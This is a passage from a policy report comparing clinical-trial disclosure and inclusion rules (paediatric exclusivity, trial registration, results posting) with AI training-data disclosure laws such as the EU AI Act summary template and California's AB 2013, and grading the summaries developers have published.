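If a rule has no denominator, nobody can say that an enrollment number is too low. Kim and colleagues found 15 cases in 2020 and 2021 in which the FDA asked for more data on minority patients after approving a cancer drug. Only the Celgene letter gave a percentage, and several others asked for "sufficient numbers" of minority patients. The vagueness also frustrates companies that want to comply. In interviews for *Strategies for enhancing participation of underrepresented patient populations in cancer clinical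 trials*, one sponsor with a good recruitment record called the definition of adequate representation "a million-dollar question".

Without an audit, a maker is no worse off giving a false or empty answer than a true one. *PLOS ONE* checked none of its checklists, and the EPA audits only a small number of pollution reports each year.

The last weakness is the lack of any consequence. In January 2017, the federal Final Rule and a similar NIH policy took effect within a day of each other. Milken Institute's *How to Improve Demographic Data Reporting?* compared trials that finished in the three years before and after. The share reporting participants' ethnicity rose from 14.4 to 23.9 percent for all trials, and from 23.6 to 52.1 percent for NIH-funded ones. These rates are low partly because they include trials that posted no results. Much of the difference is probably because researchers who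 depend on NIH want another grant, although the NIH policy also covered more kinds of trial. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, similarly finds that environmental reporting rules change behaviour mainly when they have legal force, and much less through persuasion or market pressure. But NIH's 2017 policy tied funding to reporting the numbers, so a trial with hardly any minority participants could comply as easily as any other.

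## Which rules did change what was studied?

Drug companies began testing far more medicines in children after 1997, when Congress started to reward them for it. Before then, more than 80 percent of approved drugs had no information specific to children on the label (the official prescribing instructions), according to the FDA's *Historic milestone* (2022). Doctors gave children drugs tested in adults and often had to guess the dose.

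The FDA had first tried something close to a reporting rule. From 1994, manufacturers had to review their existing data and apply for a label change if the data supported one, but they did not have to run new studies. The FDA called the response disappointing in *The Pediatric Exclusivity Provision* (2001), a report to Congress. Voluntary promises did little better. Between 1991 and 1996, companies promised 71 pediatric studies of drugs already on sale and completed 11.

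### Six extra months without competition

Under the 1997 law, the FDA sends a company a written request specifying the studies it wants, including their design, age groups and outcomes. The company may decline. If it does the studies as requested, the FDA adds six months to the patents or other protection the company still holds on products with that active ingredient, which keeps cheaper generic copies off the market for longer. The company gets the six months even if the drug fails in children.

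The reward depends mostly on how well the drug sells to adults. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a drug loses 55 percent of its sales to generics in the first six months of competition. At that rate, keeping generics out for six months is worth 0.55 × $500 million = $275 million for a drug with $1 billion in annual sales.

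By September 2000 the FDA had requested 332 studies, and companies had completed over 58 and earned the extension for 25 drugs. Yet no study under the FDA's separate compulsory rule was due until December 2000. Some companies may have hurried because they expected to be compelled, but the jump from 11 studies in six years to over 58 in under three is very large.

By May 2008 the programme had led to more than 300 studies and 148 label changes, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. In 2022 the FDA announced that more than 1,000 drugs and biologics had gained information about children. That total includes products that companies were required to study. The FDA also counts a product again each time its label changes, according to its *Pediatric Labeling Changes* page, so the number of separate products is probably smaller.

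The new labels contain information doctors could not have had otherwise. Studies of midazolam, a sedative for children having surgery, found that children with heart disease and high blood pressure in the lungs need a lower dose. Labels also include negative findings. The FDA's *Pediatric information added to labeling of 76 drugs, biologics in 2024* (2025) describes a trial of the diabetes drug saxagliptin in 164 patients aged 10 to 17 that did not show that the drug worked.

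The public pays a lot for these pediatric studies. *Labeling changes and costs for clinical trials* (Sinha, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2018) covers 141 trials, with 20,240 children, of 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. Companies extended the approved use of 29 drugs, gained a new use for three, and added safety information for 16. The median investment was $36.4 million and the median net return was $176 million. According to Brennan (2018), in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?*, the researchers suggested direct federal funding or a fixed payment for each completed study as alternatives. Sarpatwari and colleagues found a larger gap for four cancer drugs, with average trial costs of $39 million and average extra revenue of $309 million. Only one of the four was approved for children.

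The programme also leaves out drugs for which the extension is worth little. In 1994 the FDA identified the ten drugs that doctors most often prescribed to children without adequate labels. Six of them had no patent or exclusivity left to extend, and by 2001 none of the six had been studied under the programme. Newborns also benefited little, because researchers often cannot design a trial in them until they have results from older children, by which time the company may already have its reward. GAO's *Pediatric Drug Research* (2007) reported that about two-thirds of drugs prescribed to children had still not been studied and labelled for paediatric use.

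These gaps are fairly good evidence that the money caused the studies. If companies had become more interested in children's medicine, they would probably have tested some of the six old drugs too. It is much less clear whether doctors then prescribed differently. *New Clinical Information and Physician Prescribing*, an economics paper on that question, notes that there was little earlier evidence.

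### Ordering companies to do the studies

A federal court ruled in 2002 that the FDA lacked the authority to require paediatric studies by regulation, so Congress gave it that authority in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. A company seeking approval for a new drug, or for a new use, dose or form of an old one, must study it in children unless the FDA waives the requirement. Drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt.

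Companies usually miss the original deadlines for these studies. In *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, McGonigle and colleagues followed 222 studies that were due by the end of 2024. Companies completed 24 percent by the original deadline and 55 percent overall. More than half of the studies received a later due date. Of the 117 drugs, 55 percent had gained information about children on their labels. Adding an approval for children took 5.7 years on average, while adding a finding that the drug was unsafe or did not work took 8.3 years, though only seven labels gained such a finding.

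Trials in children are hard to run, and parents have little reason to enroll a child when any doctor can already prescribe the drug. But until this year the FDA also had few ways to act against companies whose trials were late. It could send a letter and publish it, but only after the final deadline had passed, and in theory it could go to court to have the drug seized. The law specifically ruled out fines, which the FDA can impose for overdue studies in adults. Those adult studies finish on time more often, though they are also easier to run.

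Congress removed the ban on fines in February 2026. According to *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026), the FDA can now seek penalties from a company that has shown a lack of due diligence, after giving it 45 days to reply to a letter. The FDA still cannot withdraw the drug's approval. Karst, a lawyer, writes that a company might avoid the duty by getting approval for a generic copy of its own drug, since generics are exempt, and then giving up the original approval. He does not know of any company that has done this.

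The two programmes overlap, and a company can earn the six months for a study it already had to do. The FDA has proposed to end this, but RAPS's *Study finds substantial revenues for cancer drugs* reports that most commenters expected fewer paediatric studies as a result. It is hard to tell how much better the reward works than the order, because companies choose which rewards to pursue and tend to pick profitable drugs that they can study. The order also covers drugs that no company would have volunteered to study.

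### Naming the main outcome in advance

The law that created the six-month extension also created ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers register a trial and state its primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge the treatment. This duty to disclose a study's plan matters because researchers usually measure many outcomes.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test it on ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each outcome has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to favour the drug by luck. The chance that at least one does so is:

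1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant benefit is about 40 percent. The chance is lower in real trials because outcomes tend to move together. Researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the data can still often report a success for a useless drug. If they named the outcome publicly beforehand, a reader can see that they switched.

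Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, funded by NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so nearly half might have reported a success if researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

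Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and there are good reasons for caution:

- Registration and the date coincide perfectly, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. The institute also became much more involved in designing its trials.
- Ordinary heart care improved, which leaves less for a new drug to add. David Gordon, a director at the institute, told Scientific American that the early trials may have been "low-hanging fruit".
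- Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked that researchers registered before publication, not before they started. Registration cannot have shaped the design of those 18 trials, though it could still have limited what researchers reported.
- In 23 of the 30 earlier trials, the published paper did name a primary outcome. What nobody could check was when the researchers had chosen it.

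The type of outcome measured also changed, but that does not seem enough to explain the fall in successes. By a rough sorting of the trials Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only four of the later ones judged the drug by a bodily measure such as blood pressure or artery width. These measures are easier to change than the number of deaths. Among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

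Larger samples show signs of the same mechanism. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, Decker and Ottaviani (2023) found a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the 5 percent significance threshold among drug trials on the registry that had not been registered in advance. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial, largely because of which results got published, and she suggests that registration in advance may reduce this bias. Registration probably changed what researchers reported as their main finding, but it had no bearing on who took part.

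### The same registry, with no one at the gate

Sponsors have often posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov late or not at all, although the law requires them to post. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 41 percent of them within the one-year legal deadline, and for 64 percent in total. The FDA had not yet fined any sponsor.

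In the early 2000s many major journals began to enforce registration by refusing papers on trials that researchers had not registered in advance. A researcher who skipped registration could lose the publication, which for many academics is the main reason to run a trial. By contrast, a sponsor who failed to post results risked only a fine that regulators were not collecting, and the paper had usually been published already.

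The 2017 Final Rule does not seem to have made safety reporting more complete, at least for knee replacement. Camasso, Herring and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials*, scored 92 trials from 0 to 7 on how completely they reported harms, and found no significant change in the scores when the rule took effect. Only 32 of the trials began after the rule, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The share of registry entries that gave the number of deaths did rise sharply, from 62 percent before the rule to 97 percent after it. The form requires an entry for deaths from any cause, which a sponsor can fill in with one number. The rule does not cover journal articles, and 78 percent of the later trials still left deaths out of theirs.

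### Sending the report to people who can act on it

Drinking water is the best example of a description alone changing conduct. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on water quality, and larger suppliers have had to mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimate that suppliers required to mail the report cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent as a result, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

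This is stronger evidence than most of the trial record offers, because smaller suppliers provide a comparison over the same years. But large suppliers might have improved faster anyway, and suppliers take their own water samples, so part of the fall could come from how they sampled. Federal law also already limited how much of each contaminant the water could contain, so a customer who read the report could see whether the supplier had broken a limit, while someone reading a table of trial participants has no similar limit to check it against.

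Doctors and patients seem to care who was in a trial when they are told. In survey experiments reported in *Representation and Extrapolation*, Alsan and colleagues (2024) varied the share of Black participants in the trials they described. Doctors who treat Black patients were more willing to prescribe a drug when its trial had been representative, by enough to close the observed gaps in prescribing of new medicines. Black patients gave more weight to evidence about a drug when more of the participants were Black, which narrowed the gap between their beliefs and those of White patients.

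The Black share of trial participants has hardly moved, even though companies should want to run representative trials if these sell more drugs. One reason is that the experiments showed doctors that share, while in practice they would have to look it up, and journal articles often omit it. Doctors may also have no rival drug with a more representative trial to switch to. The experiments relied on survey answers, which may overstate what doctors do in a busy clinic.

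Alsan and colleagues offer an explanation based on cost. Groups that have gained more from past medical advances are cheaper to recruit today, so companies keep recruiting them, and the evidence keeps fitting them best. Recruiting other groups takes time, which can delay a drug's launch. Suppose again that a drug earns $1 billion a year, that 12 percent of its patients are Black, and that a representative trial would raise their use of the drug by 10 percent. The company would gain 0.12 × 0.10 × $1 billion = $12 million a year. If the extra recruitment delayed the launch by a month, the company would lose about $83 million in sales, or roughly seven years of that gain. By comparison, the six-month extension for paediatric studies was worth $275 million on the same drug.

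### Moderna slows down

Moderna accepted a delay of this kind in 2020, when it slowed the enrolment of White volunteers in its COVID-19 vaccine trial although it was racing other companies to finish. About 10 percent of the roughly 30,000 participants, all at US sites, were Black and about 20 percent were Hispanic. Despite this effort, the Black share was still somewhat low, at about 0.75 times the census share, while the Hispanic share was about 1.1 times the census share.

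No disclosure mandate made Moderna recruit more minority volunteers for its COVID-19 vaccine trial. The US government was paying for much of the trial, and its officials had said publicly that they wanted more of these volunteers. The company also needed people of every group to trust the vaccine, and it had the counts for each group during recruitment. Few sponsors are in that position, and one trial in a pandemic is weak evidence of what other sponsors would do.

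### What the successful cases share

| Case | What the maker stood to gain or lose | Target | Who could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month extension | Median net return of $176 million | The studies in the FDA's request | FDA | More than 300 studies by 2008 |
| Required paediatric studies, before 2026 | Mainly a public letter | Named studies with deadlines | FDA, and the public in part | 24% on time, 55% completed |
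| Registering the main outcome | Publication in a major journal | One outcome, named in advance | Editors and readers | All 25 large heart trials from 2000 on |
| Posting results | Fines that the FDA had not used | A form, due within a year | Anyone | 41% on time |
| Mailed water reports | Customers' trust, legal penalties | Legal limits on contaminants | Customers and regulators | 30–44% fewer violations |
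| Moderna's trial | Government support, public trust | Shares close to the population's | Officials and the press | About 10% Black, 20% Hispanic |

Every case in the table has a measurable target and an outsider able to check it. The required studies and the posting of results had both but still went badly, and they lacked a serious consequence for non-compliance. Having money, publication or approval at stake therefore looks like the most important of the three features. This conclusion is uncertain because it rests on six cases, chosen partly because their outcomes were already known, and because paediatric studies may simply be harder to finish than a registry form.

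A financial stake also does little without a clear target. NIH can refuse a grant for a poor inclusion plan, but it lets researchers set their own recruitment goals. Johnson's *The Mandate Myth* (2025) cites a study of researchers funded by the heart, lung and blood institute in which fewer than 3 percent set goals for every demographic group. They missed their goals for Black participants 51 percent of the time and for White participants 30 percent of the time. Johnson, who has run trial recruitment in industry, thinks planning and accountability matter more than mandates. The paediatric programme suggests that a mandate can provide both if the regulator specifies which patients to include and the company loses something by leaving them out.

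## What do the laws on training data ask developers to disclose?

The two main laws on AI training data now in force, the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, require developers to describe their data, mostly where it came from and who owns it. Neither law has the clear target or the reward that made the paediatric programme work. Article 10 of the AI Act also sets a standard for the data itself, but only for AI in sensitive uses, and EU lawmakers have postponed it until December 2027 at the earliest.

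### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if it gives the model away. The AI Act calls a model general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks, as the large language models behind chatbots can. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a three-part format for the summary. The summary covers data from every stage of training, but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question.

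In the first part, the provider (the act's word for the company that puts the model on the market) identifies the model and describes the data as a whole. For each type of content it picks one of three size ranges:

| Content | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
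| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

A token is a word or part of a word. The top of the medium range for text is 10,000 times the bottom, and the figure combines all sources, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about how much any one source contributed.

The provider also has to describe the languages in the data, particularly the EU's official ones, but need not give their shares. It could truthfully list Maltese even if only one million of the model's nine trillion training tokens were Maltese. The template also has a field for regional or demographic characteristics, which applies only if the information is relevant, practicable to give and "readily available". A company that has never measured these characteristics doesn't have the information readily available, so the field is unlikely to make it start measuring them.

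The second part covers the sources, and the detail required varies a lot:

| Source | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and the type of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider crawled (copied automatically) | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site and content, and the top 10 percent of domains |
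| Users' data | Whether the provider used it, and from which products |
| AI-generated data | Which models generated it |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A short description |

A public dataset counts as "large" if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of that type used in training. At most 33 text datasets can therefore count as large, and a small collection in a minority language almost never will.

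The list of domains is probably the most revealing item. Providers rank the websites they crawled by how much content they took and name the top 10 percent. Smaller companies name the top 5 percent or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. The list doesn't show how much came from each site, and it omits sites whose content came from someone else's collection. For Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, providers need to give only a name and a link. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell the owner of an unlisted site, on request, whether they used its content.

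In the third part, the provider explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal material such as child sexual abuse images. The template explicitly excludes "data selection practices", such as filtering to make a model more capable. That exclusion may matter more for composition than anything else in the template, because a developer can greatly change the mix of its data by filtering without having to describe how.

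### What the EU summary is for

The European Commission deliberately kept the requirements vague to protect trade secrets, and it states that providers need not disclose the exact mix of their sources. According to the act's preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. A publisher who wants to sue needs to know whether a company used its website, but has little use for the proportions of everything else. The same is largely true of people whose personal data ended up in a model.

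The Commission mentions diversity among its aims. It expects companies that build products on a model to use the summary to assess how diverse the data are and, where appropriate, to take measures against discrimination or in support of linguistic and cultural diversity. The task of correcting a lopsided dataset therefore falls to these companies after training, when the summary is their only information about the data.

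The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, demand corrections, and impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether the provider trained on any particular work. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps where they cannot recover the information with reasonable effort, if they disclose and explain them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's guide to the 2026 amendments to the act, confirms that the duties on general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers kept their original dates.

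This is a reporting rule with heavy fines, much like the 2017 Final Rule for clinical trials. But it requires less information about who is in the data, since under the trial rule sponsors must at least count participants by age and sex.

### California's twelve items

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI that developers have released to Californians, paid or free, since the start of 2022. Before each release or substantial update, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a law blog post that quotes the statute at length, lists all twelve topics. They fall into five groups:

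- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- **Contents:** the number of data points, the types of data points, and whether the developer used synthetic data.
- **Legal status:** whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information.
- **History:** when the developer collected the data, when it first used them, and how and why it cleaned or modified them.
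- **Purpose:** how the datasets further the intended purpose of the system.

None of the twelve items that California requires developers to disclose mentions language, country, sex, race or age. Developers can give the number of data points as a range or an estimate. California goes further than the EU in requiring developers to explain how and why they modified their data. An honest explanation might reveal some of the filtering that the EU template leaves out.

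How much the summary reveals depends on the meaning of "high-level," which the law does not define. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) finds it unclear whether a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. An earlier version of the bill would have required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced that wording because too much detail could help competitors work out what data a model had used. The firm still argues that a single summary of all the datasets would defeat the law's purpose, because readers could not tell which owner supplied which data.

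The law exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. It has no enforcement clause of its own and sets no penalty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce the disclosure duty through its general Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to do so. The state could therefore sue a developer that posts nothing or too little.

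### xAI's challenge

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, is too vague to follow, and would force the company to reveal trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. He thought the term "high-level summary" was probably clear enough, because a precise list of topics follows it. He was less sure about the free speech claim, and wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

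xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and developers still have to comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, so a ruling either way would leave the constitutional question open.

As the judge understood it, AB 2013 has a different purpose from the EU summary. In his view the law gives consumers information for choosing between models, and nothing in its wording suggests that California wants to influence what the models produce. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical data, to judge how reliable the model will be. She could not learn this from a summary that mentions only "publicly available internet data". He conceded that the litigation might still show that high-level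 summaries are of limited use for important decisions.

This reasoning also makes it harder for California to go beyond disclosure. The judge treated the law as a rule about product information partly because it does not regulate models according to their data. If the legislature set targets for what datasets contain, a developer could argue much more plausibly that the state was trying to shape its model's views. This problem never arose with the trial rules, because a list of patients is not speech in the way that a chatbot's answers might be.

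### Article 10 sets a standard for the data

Article 10 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The data used to train and test such a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and statistically appropriate for the people the provider intends it to be used on. Providers must also check the data for biases and gaps and take steps to correct them.

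Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the closest counterpart to an inclusion rule in the AI laws. Under it, a regulator could object to a CV-sorting tool because its training data included too few women, even if the provider had fully documented the shortage. The possible fines are as high as those for failing to publish the required summary of training data. In one respect Article 10 is stronger than the 1993 NIH rule, because it applies to the dataset the provider actually used, while the NIH rule applies mainly to the study plan.

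The act also points to a reference population, although the provider has some control over which one. Suppose a company sells a tool for hiring engineers in Germany and 20 percent of applicants are women. A training set of 1,000 past applications, 200 of them from women, matches that share and gives a ratio of 1. It may still be too small to show whether the tool ranks women unfairly, just as most trials are too small to detect a sex difference. The act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

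Technical standards were supposed to fill in such details, but they were late, which was a main reason for the delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and exam software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Cooley gives August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

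Under the amendments, a system that reaches the market before those dates may stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A CV sorter launched in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years with its original data. If regulators treated retraining on a better dataset as a significant design change, a provider that improved its data would have to meet the full rules, which it could have avoided by leaving the data alone.

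EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race or health, so a company could reasonably say that it was not allowed to check its dataset for racial bias. Another amendment by the European Parliament and Council now lets developers of any AI system or model, high-risk or not, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they delete it afterwards. The amendment does not require developers of general-purpose models to check for bias.

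Outside checks will be limited. Among the stand-alone uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an independent assessor, so the maker of a CV-sorting system assesses its own compliance. The Commission may also relax Article 10 for products whose safety laws already give equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify them.

A company that builds a high-risk tool on another company's language model may not know what data the model was trained on. The act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information the supplier will provide so that the tool can comply. That information could include details missing from the public summary, though only the customer would see them.

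### Rules that ask about patients

US health rules explicitly require disclosures about patient groups. The federal health department certifies the electronic record systems that vendors sell to hospitals. Its HTI-1 rule, issued in January 2024, requires certified vendors that supply a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, to show users 31 "source attributes" describing it. The requirement took effect in January 2025. The attributes include whom the developer included in and excluded from the training data, how representative the data were by race, ethnicity, sex, age and other characteristics, and how relevant they were to the place where doctors will use the tool.

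This is still a reporting rule, but the description goes to hospitals, which know their own patients and can refuse to switch the tool on. It is therefore more likely to affect a decision than a summary on a developer's website. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the source-attribute requirement as part of a wider deregulation. If the final rule does so, hospitals would have to ask vendors for the information themselves.

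The FDA reviews many AI tools that diagnose or guide treatment as medical devices. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers describe the demographic make-up of their training and test data, compare the patients in those data with the patients doctors will use the device on, and report how well the device works in different groups. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA can refuse to authorise a device if the evidence does not support its intended use. No regulator has a power that strong under the two laws on general-purpose models.

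### How much can a reader work out?

| Rule | What it asks about the mix of data | Reference population | Dates | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Broad size ranges, languages, top domains; demographics if readily available | None | New models from August 2025; older ones by August 2027 | Reporting rule |
| California AB 2013 | Number and types of data points | None | From January 2026 | Reporting rule |
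| AI Act, Article 10 | Data must be sufficiently representative | People on whom the provider intends the system to be used | December 2027 and August 2028 | Closest to an inclusion rule |
| US health-IT rule | Representativeness by race, sex, age and other traits | The tool's intended setting | From January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 | Reporting rule |
| FDA device guidance | Demographics of training and test data | Intended patients | Draft, January 2025 | Recommendation |

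None of these is a planning rule like FDORA's or a study requirement like the paediatric one.

Readers can still learn something about composition from the EU summary. Providers must link to their large public datasets, so a researcher can download one and count its languages, though the provider may have filtered it heavily before training. Sorting the domain list by country endings, such as .pl for Poland, would show roughly how many Polish sites are among the biggest sources, but not how much Polish text the model saw.

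Even an exact figure would not show whether the model had learned from enough Polish. If a provider volunteered that 1 percent of its text was Polish, that share would be roughly 0.13 times Poland's share of the EU's population (about 8 percent), a severe shortage, but twice its share of the world's population (about 0.5 percent). Neither the AI Act's public summary nor AB 2013 provides a basis for choosing between these comparisons.

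## What have developers published, and how good is it?

AI developers have published at least 80 summaries of their training data under the EU's AI Act, and most give little detail. The most complete come mainly from small or publicly funded projects. The companies behind the best-known chatbots all eventually filed something, but by August 2026 none had listed the websites it copied.

### Few summaries until fines were possible

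In the year before enforcement began in August 2026, the large developers kept releasing models and mostly ignored the EU's template. Warso and Keller's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (Open Future, 2025) collected everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had written about the training data of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. Each company had put a short passage in its technical documentation. OpenAI's was one sentence mentioning the public internet, partners, users, and its own trainers and researchers. All three had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to publishing a proper summary.

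*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, which found none. A wider search then found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The paper also grades a fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, which followed the template's structure but did not mention the AI Act.

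The number of published summaries rose quickly once fines were possible. Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries and 20 models that lacked a required one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries found and 46 missing. In August MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

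The timing suggests that the threat of a fine influenced developers more than the duty itself did, much as NIH-funded researchers posted more results when their grants depended on it. But the reporting rate did not rise after August. The August figures imply a rate of 66 percent (39 of 59 summaries), and the later ones imply 63 percent (80 of 126). Both rates are rough. The real rate may be lower because the 80 include old Microsoft models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which do not need a summary until August 2027. It may also be higher because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary.

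### How the lab grades a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 small items, such as whether the provider gave its name. An assessor awards 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a poor or missing one, then weights the mark by the item's importance. Each item counts towards one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which reflects whether someone such as a publisher or a privacy regulator could find the information and act on it.

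A second person then checks the marks. The two recorded no disagreements over the first five documents, but this is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because a checker who has seen the first marks is more likely to agree with them than one who marks the documents independently.

The lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries so far (each row includes the plus grades):

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
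|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Every OpenAI and Anthropic summary in the table has a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document received the only F.

The grades are somewhat harsh because the lab counts optional fields as if they were compulsory. The lab wanted to reward developers who disclose more than the law requires, which is reasonable, but a C does not prove that a company broke the law.

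The grades can also be generous. The lab leaves out items that do not apply, so a developer with few kinds of data has fewer ways to lose marks. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. Bria scored 100 percent for transparency in every section on data sources, although readers learn hardly anything about what the images show.

In *GPT-5.5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab gave OpenAI's summary 87 percent for correctness. The lab deducted marks for faults such as badly formatted dates and a missing link to the official copy. Like other outsiders, it has not seen the data and cannot check whether the summary is true, so a fluent but false summary could score very well.

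The letter grades also depend on how the section marks are combined. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall mark as the average of the marks for eight sections. GPT-5.5's eight published usefulness marks average 58 percent, but the AI Accountability Lab gives it a total of 47.5 percent, a D+. The lab probably pooled all the items by weight instead. A simple average would probably have raised GPT-5.5's usefulness grade to a C, since the lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model a C for transparency at 56.5 percent. The choice of method makes far too little difference to close the gap between the C summaries and the A summaries.

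None of the 242 items gives credit for a balanced dataset, so a developer that trained a model only on English and documented this carefully could earn an A.

### What the large developers leave out

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) answers the template's question about its most-crawled domains with types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists types and adds that the sites include .com, .org and .net addresses. Neither company named a website, and the lab found in August that no provider had. Anthropic's summary doesn't show whether the data include Reddit, which, the lab pointed out, sued the company in 2025 for allegedly copying its users' comments.

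Both companies named Common Crawl, but neither stated which releases it used, and each release contains different pages. If a developer named the releases, a researcher could download them and count, for example, the pages in Estonian. Without that information, researchers can work out almost nothing about the composition of OpenAI's training data from the only large public dataset it named.

Other answers are equally hard to use:

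- **Size.** OpenAI ticked the largest range for text, images, audio and video, and Anthropic did so for both types of data it used. According to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an online dataset of the filings, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are also in the top range for text. The range has no upper limit, so it cannot distinguish between them.
- **Languages.** OpenAI describes its data as multilingual, with strong coverage of English and substantial coverage of the EU's official languages, but it does not list them. Anthropic gives seven examples, from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton. Neither gives a share for any language.
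- **People.** The lab noted that OpenAI gave no national, regional or demographic details.
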